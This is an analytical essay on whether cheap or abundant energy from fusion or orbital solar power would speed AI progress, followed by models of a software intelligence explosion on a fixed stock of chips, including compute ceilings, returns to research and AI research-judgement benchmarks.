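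If the equipment lasts five years, the capital costs $7.2 billion a year, about ten times as much. With free electricity, the owner could spend the $0.7 billion on more of the same equipment and have about 10% more compute. The computing power that chipmakers sell has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 10% increase takes about five weeks:

ln 1.097 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.10 years

The gain in capability is smaller, about eleven days of frontier progress by Ho and colleagues' slope.

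The answer changes with the assumptions, but usually not by much:

| Change to the assumptions | Electricity bill per year | Extra compute if power were free | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.70 billion | 10% | 5 weeks |
| PUE of 1.4 | $0.81 billion | 11% | 6 weeks |
| Average load of 70% | $0.49 billion | 7% | 4 weeks |
| Equipment lasts three years | $0.70 billion | 6% | 3 weeks |
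| Electricity at 27 cents per kWh | $2.7 billion | 38% | 18 weeks |

Epoch AI's default PUE for owners like xAI is 1.4, which may be more accurate than 1.2. The 27 cents is Newkirk and colleagues' estimate for off-grid solar power in West Texas. An owner paying that much has already accepted a high price in exchange for speed, and would gain the most from a cheaper source. Including interest and staff, which the calculation leaves out, would make electricity a smaller share of the total.

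Rental prices also suggest that electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Meta's Llama 3.1 training run needed about 1.7 kW for each H100, including cooling. At 7 cents per kWh, that power costs about 12 cents an hour, or 5% of the $2.40 market rent for an H100 in Newkirk's study.

All of this applies to a single data centre owner. If every data centre got free electricity at once, the owners would all try to spend the savings on chips. Memory makers and packaging plants can't expand quickly, so much of the money would go into higher prices for the same number of chips.

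### Idle chips and earlier delivery

If 20% of all AI chips stood idle for lack of power, switching them on would multiply running compute by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. That is about three months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew in proportion, frontier progress would move ahead by about three and a half weeks. The gain would happen only once, and then chips would be the limit again.

The 20% is an assumption, and probably a high one, because many of the chips not yet running are still being shipped or installed. Unlimited electricity would be worth about three weeks of growth if only 5% of chips lack power, and almost seven months if 40% do.

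Faster delivery can be worth more than free or unlimited power that comes late. If every new data centre opened six months sooner, and the chips were ready, the world would have about 1.6 times as much compute on any given date. For a single owner with chips in storage, getting power a year earlier can be worth as much as decades of cheaper electricity, as the comparison of power sources in West Texas showed. So the date a new technology can supply a data centre matters more than its eventual price, and fusion does badly on that measure.

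### Four years after ignition

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, whereas existing nuclear plants split heavy ones. The fuel has to become a plasma, an electrically charged gas, and in most designs must be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius. For decades, researchers put more energy into heating the plasma than they got back from it.

In December 2022, scientists at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, used giant lasers to crush a tiny fuel pellet. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy, and the fusion reaction released 3.15. As Booth explains in *Why the AI Industry Is Betting on a Fusion Energy Breakthrough* (2025), this was the first time anyone had reached scientific break-even, the point at which fusion yields as much energy as it took to heat the plasma. Physicists call the ratio of energy released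 to energy delivered Q, so NIF achieved a Q of about 1.5.

The reaction was a breakthrough in physics, but it has supplied no electricity. It released less than 1 kWh of energy, while the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, nearly a hundred times as much. Almost four years later, *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026) reported that no fusion experiment had yet produced more electricity than its facility used. In the meantime, xAI built Colossus 2 and brought nearly a gigawatt of computing into use, powered by gas turbines.

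A power plant has to reach engineering break-even, which means generating enough electricity to run itself. A rough calculation gives the Q this takes. Suppose a reactor puts 1 unit of heat into the plasma and fusion adds Q units. A steam turbine might turn 40% of the total into electricity. If the heating equipment is 50% efficient, it needs 2 units of electricity to deliver its 1 unit of heat, so the plant breaks even when:

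0.4 × (Q + 1) = 2

That gives a Q of 4. At a Q of 1, the plant would make 0.8 units of electricity for every 2 it used. At a Q of 10, it would make 4.4 and have 2.4 left over, some of which would go to pumps, cooling and other equipment. The plant would also have to run for months at a time, while NIF's reaction lasted a fraction of a second.

Fusion companies have raised $14.2 billion since 2021, according to Marshall (2026), *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*. That is a lot for an unproven technology, but the biggest American cloud companies spend almost as much on AI in a week. Some of the largest fusion investments came in 2021, before the NIF result, so that result doesn't explain all of investors' enthusiasm.

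### SPARC and ARC

The best-funded fusion company is Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is finishing SPARC, a test reactor in Massachusetts. SPARC is a tokamak, which uses magnets to hold plasma in a ring. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), written on the company's behalf in August 2026, said that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". The operators will start with a low-power test and raise the power gradually until Q passes 1.

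CFS has some reason for confidence. It designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so the machine could fall far short and still pass 1. Tokamaks have decades of experiments behind them. The company's chief scientist says outside experts mainly doubted that it could build the magnets, which use a newer kind of superconductor to produce a very strong field in a small machine. CFS has now tested 13 of the main magnets and found them almost identical. But this account comes from a company that is still raising money, and nobody has yet run the whole machine.

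SPARC should produce 50 to 100 MW of fusion power, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). That power will be heat, not electricity. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to generate electricity at ARC, a plant in Virginia that should deliver about 400 MW to the grid in the early 2030s. Google has agreed to buy 200 MW of that output.

In June 2026 CFS published design papers that it said "confirm" that ARC will produce more electricity than it uses. Some researchers replied that only results from a working reactor could validate the predictions, and that large engineering problems remained (Gibney, 2026, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*). A plant of this type has to make its own tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that it burns as fuel, and its inner walls have to withstand constant neutron bombardment.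 SPARC's first results will provide little evidence of how long those walls last.

### Helion's dates

Helion, based in Washington state, has promised fusion electricity sooner than anyone else. In 2023 it agreed to sell Microsoft power from its first plant, Orion, by 2028, with at least 50 MW planned. In June 2026 the state's health department granted Orion two licences, one for handling radioactive materials and one for radioactive emissions to the air (Łysoń, 2026, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*).

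The schedule has still slipped. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. On the site, Helion now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them. A Helion executive told a conference that the company ruled out full output of 50 MW in 2028 ("in no universe"), and it now expects to reach that level in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. The executive also said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it isn't clear whether Orion has to supply any electricity by then.

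Helion has also lowered its goal for Polaris, the prototype that came before Orion. Polaris was supposed to generate more electricity than it consumed as early as 2024. Helion now aims only to show that Polaris can generate some electricity from fusion.

The company's method avoids the steam turbine. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other at about a million miles an hour. When they collide and fuse, the plasma pushes against the surrounding magnetic field, and the machine draws electricity directly from the changing field. David Kirtley, the chief executive, told Booth that the machine recovers about 96% of the energy put into it, which would leave fusion to supply only the other 4%. The design depends heavily on that number, because at 80% fusion would have to supply 20%, five times as much.

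Two physicists published papers critical of Helion's approach in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner questioned the assumption that the fuel's ions, which do the fusing, can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that its energy recovery is much better than older estimates, and that it can complete each pulse before the ions cool. Nicolas told Neuhauser he was pessimistic about every fusion company, so he may be too harsh on this one. But Helion publishes less of its research than its competitors, and Kirtley declined to share results from Polaris. Without those results, the missed dates are the best public evidence of how the work is going.

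### From one plant to twenty gigawatts

One ARC plant could run about a third of Colossus 2. The chips that Nvidia makes in 2026 need nearly 20 GW of IT power, or about 24 GW with cooling and losses at a PUE of 1.2. Supplying that much would take 60 ARC plants. If the first opened in 2032 and the number opening doubled every year, 64 would open in 2038. Chip output will also have changed considerably by then.

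Helion still has to show that its generator works, but Kirtley's stated goal is to build one a day. At 50 MW each, that would add about 18 GW a year, enough to matter to AI. Small factory-made units should also be faster to build in large numbers than large plants.

The expected dates for fusion have moved closer. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led a 2020 government report that said the United States could build a pilot plant by the early 2040s. He now thinks the mid-2030s are possible. But a pilot plant in 2035 would come too late to power this decade's training runs.

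### Data centres in orbit

The main advantage of orbital solar power over fusion is that it uses technology that already works. A satellite in an orbit that follows the boundary between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square metre. A panel in a sunny desert averages about a quarter of its peak output over the year, so the same panel would collect roughly five times as much energy in orbit. It would need few batteries, no land and no grid connection.

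Google announced its version, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. In one design, 81 satellites carrying Google's TPU chips fly in a cluster about two kilometres across and exchange data by laser, so they could work together like racks in a data centre. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

SpaceX's plan, Starmind, is far larger. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that SpaceX's chief financial officer said in September 2026 that the company aimed to launch the first satellites in 2027. The first model, AI1, would average about 120 kW for computing, roughly what one Nvidia rack of 72 chips uses. *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (The News International, 2026) gives 150 kW, a wingspan of 70 metres and a cooling system that pumps liquid through radiators. At 120 kW each, SpaceX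 would need about 7,900 satellites to match the IT power of Colossus 2.

Critics often start with the heat. There is no air in orbit to carry it away, so a satellite has to radiate it, and the amount it can radiate depends on the area and temperature of its radiators:

P = 2 ε σ A T⁴

Here P is the heat in watts, A is the area of a flat radiator that emits from both sides, and T is its temperature in kelvin. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10^-8, and ε, which measures how well the surface emits, is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 60 °C, or 333 kelvin, each square metre radiates about 1,250 watts, so 120 kW needs about 96 square metres. Heat from the Sun and the Earth would increase the area needed somewhat. But the satellite's solar panels, at 25% efficiency, would cover about 350 square metres, so the radiators would not be its largest part.

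Elon Musk has called the argument over radiators "bizarre" and pointed out that SpaceX already has 10,000 satellites in orbit. The formula supports him to the extent that no law of physics prevents cooling in orbit. But those satellites handle communications and have much less heat to remove. Radiators, pumps and coolant also add weight that a rocket has to lift.

Launch capacity is a more serious limit. SpaceX's long-term goal is to add 100 GW of orbital computing a year, and the company acknowledged in its stock market filing that this "will require thousands of launches per year". It would use its Starship rocket, which has reached orbit twice. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. If "thousands" means 2,000, each launch would have to carry 50 MW, and 145 launches would deliver about 7 GW a year. If it means 10,000,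 they would deliver about 1.5 GW. Both figures assume that Starship carries nothing else.

Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed Starmind's licence, but the launch figures come from SpaceX's filing and from public approvals, so they don't depend on his opinion.

We can infer little about timing from the licence. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* reports that in November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised up to a million satellites, with the first to be in place by 2033. SpaceX would meet that deadline by launching one satellite, and it posted no bond that it would forfeit by missing it. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 km, but SpaceX wants to put nearly all of them higher. The FCC also declined to judge whether orbital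 data centres make commercial sense.

Cost is the other difficulty. Free electricity on the ground would save the owner of Colossus 2 about a tenth of what it spends on equipment, so sunlight in orbit can't save much more than that. A ground site equivalent to a 120 kW satellite would use about $440,000 of electricity over five years. Launching a very light satellite, at 10 kg per kilowatt, would cost the same amount if the launch price were about $370 per kilogram. For a satellite twice as heavy, the price would have to be about $180 per kilogram. Google used a similar threshold in its study, $200 per kilogram, and thought launch prices might fall that far by the mid-2030s.

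Even if launches were cheap, a data centre in orbit would still have the added costs of radiators and of chips that fail where nobody can replace them. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, whose estimates for computing in orbit range from about 1.5 times to more than three times the price of computing on Earth. The case for orbit therefore has to rest on getting more power, or getting it sooner, rather than on lower cost. SpaceX itself plans to have 5 to 10 GW of data centres on the ground by 2027.

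Orbital power would not ease a shortage of chips either. Current Nvidia systems provide 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 100 GW of satellites would need 120 million H100-equivalents, about five times what Nvidia makes in 2026.

### When AI would need an energy breakthrough

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the future of AI depends on an energy breakthrough. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in August 2026 that if fusion supplied most of America's electricity, "it solves all the problems" that AI's energy demand creates. Both have invested in fusion companies. Altman put $375 million into Helion in 2021, and Schmidt, an investor in Pacific Fusion, was speaking at the company's new test site in New Mexico. Their argument still deserves an answer, because the small gains above were calculated for AI at its present size.

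The argument becomes stronger if chip production keeps growing. Suppose that Nvidia's output continues to rise 2.5-fold a year and its chips deliver 40% more computing per watt each year. The power needed to run each year's new chips would then grow about 1.8-fold annually:

| Year | IT power needed for that year's new chips |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 GW |
| 2027 | 36 GW |
| 2028 | 64 GW |
| 2029 | 114 GW |
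| 2030 | about 200 GW |

In 2030 alone, buyers would need more than the 172 GW of rated capacity that the United States has added since 2010. Some of the chips would go to other countries, and the memory shortage may prevent growth this fast. But if the factories kept up, power would very likely become the binding constraint, and it would stay binding as long as chip output grew faster than the electricity supply.

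New power would then change the growth rate of compute as well as its level. Suppose builders could increase AI's electricity supply by only 40% a year. If efficiency also improved by 40% a year, compute would grow 1.96-fold annually instead of the 2.5-fold that chip production would allow. After three years, the world would have less than half the compute it would have had without the power shortage. Based on the slope Ho and colleagues measured, the direct loss would be a little under three months of frontier progress. The effect is much larger in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which better algorithms also require growing compute. If research compute slowed in proportion, the time horizon's growth rate would fall by about a quarter for as long as the shortage lasted.

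A sudden new supply could also come from existing technology. China's rapid growth in generating capacity has come mostly from ordinary solar panels and wind turbines. Off-grid solar power with batteries is available in the American desert too. At 27 cents per kWh instead of 7, it would raise the annual cost of a site like Colossus 2 by about 25%, a smaller penalty than orbit carries in any of the cost models. If a 131 MW site took up 5,000 acres, 100 GW of such sites would cover about 2% of Texas, so land is not obviously a barrier. Developers would still need batteries, transformers and permits, and a shortage of any of these could make a compact reactor attractive at almost any price.

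Cheap electricity would matter more if chips became much cheaper. If the capital cost of a megawatt of computing fell to a tenth of its level at Colossus 2, the electricity bill would be about as large as the annual cost of the equipment, and free power would let an owner afford almost twice as much compute. Capital costs could fall that far if automated factories made chips in vast numbers. For now, the scarcity of memory is raising them.

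Fusion would probably come too late to relieve the worst of the power shortage. If chip output grows as in the table, the shortage would be worst around 2029 or 2030, before ARC is due to open and long before anyone could build dozens of plants like it. Developers would have to rely on gas, solar panels, batteries and whatever grid connections they could get in those years. Fusion could support growth in the 2030s if AI companies still want hundreds of new gigawatts a year by then and the factories can make the chips.

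## How far AI research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips

A new power plant speeds up AI progress only by letting more chips run. If AI systems could improve AI software fast enough on the chips already running, progress could accelerate without extra power. Forethought, a research organisation, has published much of the case for this kind of acceleration, called a software intelligence explosion. Its report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that one could begin once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more and better artificial researchers, who would then find further improvements. Past improvements have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the research could keep getting faster.

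The main objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Chips and electricity would then limit the pace of AI research even after AI had taken it over. But if research can speed up without more chips, a power shortage might do little to slow AI progress once AI is doing the research.

### The ceiling that compute sets

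Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this formula:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labour, human or artificial. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. At ρ = 0, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, though each addition helps less than the last. When ρ is below 0, there are some shortages that no amount of labour can make up for. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

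Suppose that labour grows without limit while compute stays the same. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains:

Y → a^(1/ρ) × K

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Software progress could become at most 32 times as fast as today, however many researchers there were and however clever they became. The table gives the ceilings for other values, along with the speed of progress at 900 times today's labour. The 900 comes from a scenario in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast.

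| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 900 times the labour | Ceiling | Ceiling with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 | 8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 64 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | none | none |

The ceiling is proportional to compute, K. If a power source let every laboratory run twice as many chips, a ceiling of 32 would rise to 64 and stay there until compute grew again.

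Below the ceiling, the gain from extra compute is smaller. At ρ = −0.2, doubling compute makes software progress about 40% faster with today's level of labour and 72% faster with 900 times as much. Extra chips, and the electricity to run them, would therefore speed up research more after AI had taken it over than they would now.

### Davidson's case that compute is a weak brake

Nobody has a good measurement of ρ for AI research. Researchers at Epoch AI borrowed a value from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. That puts ρ near −0.4 and the ceiling near 6, and they argued that this limit would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that most estimates of ρ from across the economy are too low for AI. Those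 estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100.

The manufacturing figure is a poor guide to AI research, partly because the economic studies cover situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. Artificial researchers could change that ratio by factors of thousands, and no one has tested the formula in that range. The studies also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. These points don't provide a better figure to use instead.

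Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. One objection is that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

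This is the best evidence in Davidson's case, because it is about something that actually happened. But laboratories were also hiring quickly during that decade, and the extra staff could have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments. Small experiments can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale, so a test on a small model would have understated it.

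The last step is to estimate the ceiling, meaning how much unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress. Davidson finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, because these researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process, which isn't possible to the same extent in a washing-machine factory. Davidson therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This reasoning rests largely on conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe the ceiling is low.

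Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training compute in less than a year. He expects compute to matter little at first and a lot later. Under the formula, though, the value of ρ makes a difference quite early. With 900 times the labour, progress is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object to using such formulas for very large increases in labour. Even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much the researchers discover.

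### What four laboratories' records show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory that can easily replace one with the other should respond by using far more compute per employee. They fitted the equation:

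ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant

K is research compute, H the number of staff, w their average pay, p the price of compute, and σ the elasticity of substitution. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. An elasticity above 1 means that ρ is positive and compute sets no ceiling on how far research can speed up.

They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. Each FLOP had become cheaper, but the biggest models had grown so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than researchers' pay. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

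The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no company published its research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of possible frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. The second version estimates how laboratories respond when this number changes, but it never changes in the data, so the estimate deserves less weight than its small standard error suggests.

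The one-third figure also conflicts with Epoch AI's later estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. That leaves nine-tenths for experiments and other work, which is nine times as much as the final runs used, not a third as much. Using the wrong ratio could make both elasticities wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it stayed the same, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error.

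OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025. If a tenth of the research half still went to final training runs, those runs used only about 5% of the total, and other research used 45%. A laboratory that gets more power can therefore speed up its research a good deal without training a larger model.

AI systems that do research use some of the same chips as experiments. On a fixed stock of chips, each additional system leaves less compute for experiments, unless the software becomes more efficient. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

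### Whether ideas run out too quickly

Even if compute were not a limit, a software explosion could stall because improvements get harder to find. Economists measure this with a number called the returns to research, r, which is 1 if doubling the total amount of research doubles the efficiency of software, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the added researchers more than make up for the extra work the next doubling needs, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. In the simplest case, with no duplicated effort, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 11% less time at r = 1.2 and 19% more at r = 0.8.

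Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. Its simulations hold compute fixed and start by speeding up software progress 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. At least three years of ordinary AI progress happen within one year in about 60% of the simulations, and at least ten years in about 20%. But the simulations set ρ to 0, so they leave out a hard ceiling on speed.

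Ho and Whitfill get a much lower r from OpenAI's growth after 2022. They estimate that software efficiency grew about threefold a year, research compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. Compute was about two-thirds of research costs, so the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.95. In a software explosion, only labour grows. If labour accounts for a third of the input, doubling it raises research effort by 26%, and the effective return falls to a third of r, or about 0.3. Their estimate of r from counts of published papers on language models was higher, at 1.89, but a third of that is still only 0.63.

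Whitfill and Wu work out how the two obstacles combine:

| How compute and labour combine | Condition for a software explosion |
|---|---|
| Labour easily replaces compute (elasticity above 1) | r above 1 |
| The borderline case (elasticity of 1) | r × labour's share of research above 1 |
| Research needs both (elasticity below 1) | improvements get easier to find as software gets better |

If improvements got easier to find, even a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So an elasticity below 1 practically rules out endless acceleration, but it still allows a temporary burst. At ρ = −0.2, the first wave of AI researchers could make software progress ten times as fast until the easier ideas ran out.

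*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds the further condition that AI must both take over more kinds of research task and use less compute on the tasks it already does. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if it only takes over more tasks, the same chips are spread more thinly. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Each must exceed 1, and both did in 49% of simulations.

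Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The efficiency figure could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52, and 45% of the uncertainty in the result comes from not knowing how fast AI is getting cheaper to run. The model tests whether artificial researchers could replace human ones quickly enough but leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it doesn't address Epoch AI's objection.

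Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop can sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 15%. The index combines many benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Opus 4.7. Between February 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic's best models gained about 16 points, and by the end of that period its staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. That works out at about 9% a point, and the researchers think the staff overestimated the gain. The loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself over that period, though it was getting stronger.

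### Forecasts for slower compute growth

The opposite assumption, that compute alone drives research, produces the longest delays. Whitfill and colleagues, whose forecast puts month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 if OpenAI's compute slows as projected, use this relationship:

growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

The exponent of 0.45 means that ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold. This was checked on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their methods. On logarithmic axes, parallel straight lines accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families, though the trend flattened somewhat among the largest models.

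Slower growth delays the hardest tasks most, because AI reaches them after the slowdown has begun. AI reaches an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than on the old trend, and a 50% success rate four years later. If the flattening is real, AI reaches a 50% success rate even on week-long tasks seven years later than on the old trend, instead of two.

In a version of the model that includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. We can learn little from this about a software explosion, because the number of human researchers doesn't rise when software improves.

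The study's dates already look too late. It started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but Tadepalli notes that on newer tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR's measurements at Anthropic also fit poorly with a model that gives training compute so large a role, because progress there sped up in 2026 without faster growth in training compute.

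### Better judgement in place of more experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, with 40 hours of chip time per attempt. *TasteVal* also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

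Each model's score depended on how much compute it needed to match a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best expert, which gives it a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

In the production function, better judgement acts like a larger K. At ρ = −0.2, a multiplier of 2.3 would raise the ceiling from 32 to about 74 with no new chips or power. The multiplier doubles about every three months, while the computing power of new chips, growing 2.5-fold a year, takes about nine. If TasteVal's trend carried over to real laboratories and continued, judgement would soon matter more to research than any plausible power supply. But models passed a multiplier of 1 only in 2026, and below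 that level a laboratory gains nothing, because it can leave the decisions to its best people.

There are good reasons to doubt that the trend carries over. The problems were small, and the researchers could score an answer quickly and clearly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though that is too few problems to be sure. The models were also reaching good answers much sooner, but the quality of their final answers, regardless of compute, was still doubling only every 14.6 months.

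None of 540 submissions from the models contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this doesn't suggest that the models lagged behind people, but it's still unclear whether they could find the deeper ideas that a long explosion would need. TasteVal also doesn't test how well they choose problems to work on. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation.

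Longer thinking can also reduce the need for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it needed about 28% less experimental compute for the same result, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include no saving. Each attempt cost 53% more overall. The extra thinking runs on chips too, so the laboratory still depends on its power supply.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI directed every experiment and the laboratory spent nothing on human researchers, the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending, as they probably do at OpenAI. On these figures, better judgement makes the loop self-sustaining only when AI has replaced almost all human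 researchers.

### Three feedback loops, and where energy enters

AI could speed up its own development through chips as well as software:

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms and training data | experiments |
| Chip technology | chip designs and manufacturing methods | months of production for each new design |
| Chip production | the number of factories, and the machines in them | three to five years to build a factory |

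Energy affects the software loop least. More electricity lets a laboratory run more experiments and more artificial researchers, but only until all its chips are running. In the chip-technology loop, factories must make the newly designed chips before data centres can use them, so extra power can't make them arrive sooner. Better designs also tend to do more work per watt, which eases a power shortage.

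In the chip-production loop, doubling the number of chips roughly doubles the power needed, unless the chips become more efficient. If power generation grows more slowly than chip factories do, power limits how fast the whole loop can run. A cheap, mass-produced reactor would matter most in this loop, but it would not start it. AI and robots would first have to make chip factories much faster to build.

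A weaker version of this loop already operates through revenue, because better models earn more money to spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that the effects of such loops can combine, so AI progress could accelerate even if the software loop were too weak to cause this alone. The pace of such an acceleration would depend on construction, and electricity and local opposition would be among its limits. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

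### Does ordinary compute growth make an explosion likelier?

Forecasts of a software explosion usually hold compute fixed. According to a 2026 argument, growth in compute is not in itself a reason to think the real odds are higher, though some writers claim it is. The product of software efficiency and compute grows at the sum of their two growth rates, and an explosion requires that sum to keep rising. Compute that grows at a steady rate adds the same amount to the sum every year, so only software can make it rise.

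The argument seems to overlook that compute also helps to improve the software. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the elasticity is 1, and that r and labour's share s take Ho and Whitfill's values of 0.95 and one-third. Because r × s is below 1, software progress would fade on a fixed stock of chips. If compute grows instead, software efficiency settles into steady growth:

annual growth of software = (annual growth of compute)^(1 ÷ (1/r − s))

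With these values the exponent is 1.39. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency grows about 3.6-fold. If a power shortage holds compute growth to 1.96-fold, as in the earlier example, software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold. The shortage slows software progress considerably, but the growth rate doesn't rise over time in either case. If r × s were above 1, software progress would accelerate even on fixed chips, and extra compute would only make the explosion happen sooner. The argument therefore still holds, because steady compute growth doesn't change whether the condition for an explosion is met.

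A higher ceiling still makes it easier to reach what Davidson defines as an explosion, a 100,000-fold gain within a year. Compute also affects when the process can start, because AI must first become good enough to do the research, and larger training runs help it get there. A power shortage around 2029 could therefore delay a software explosion even if the explosion, once begun, needed no more power.

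## Anthropic in 2026: faster progress without faster growth in training compute

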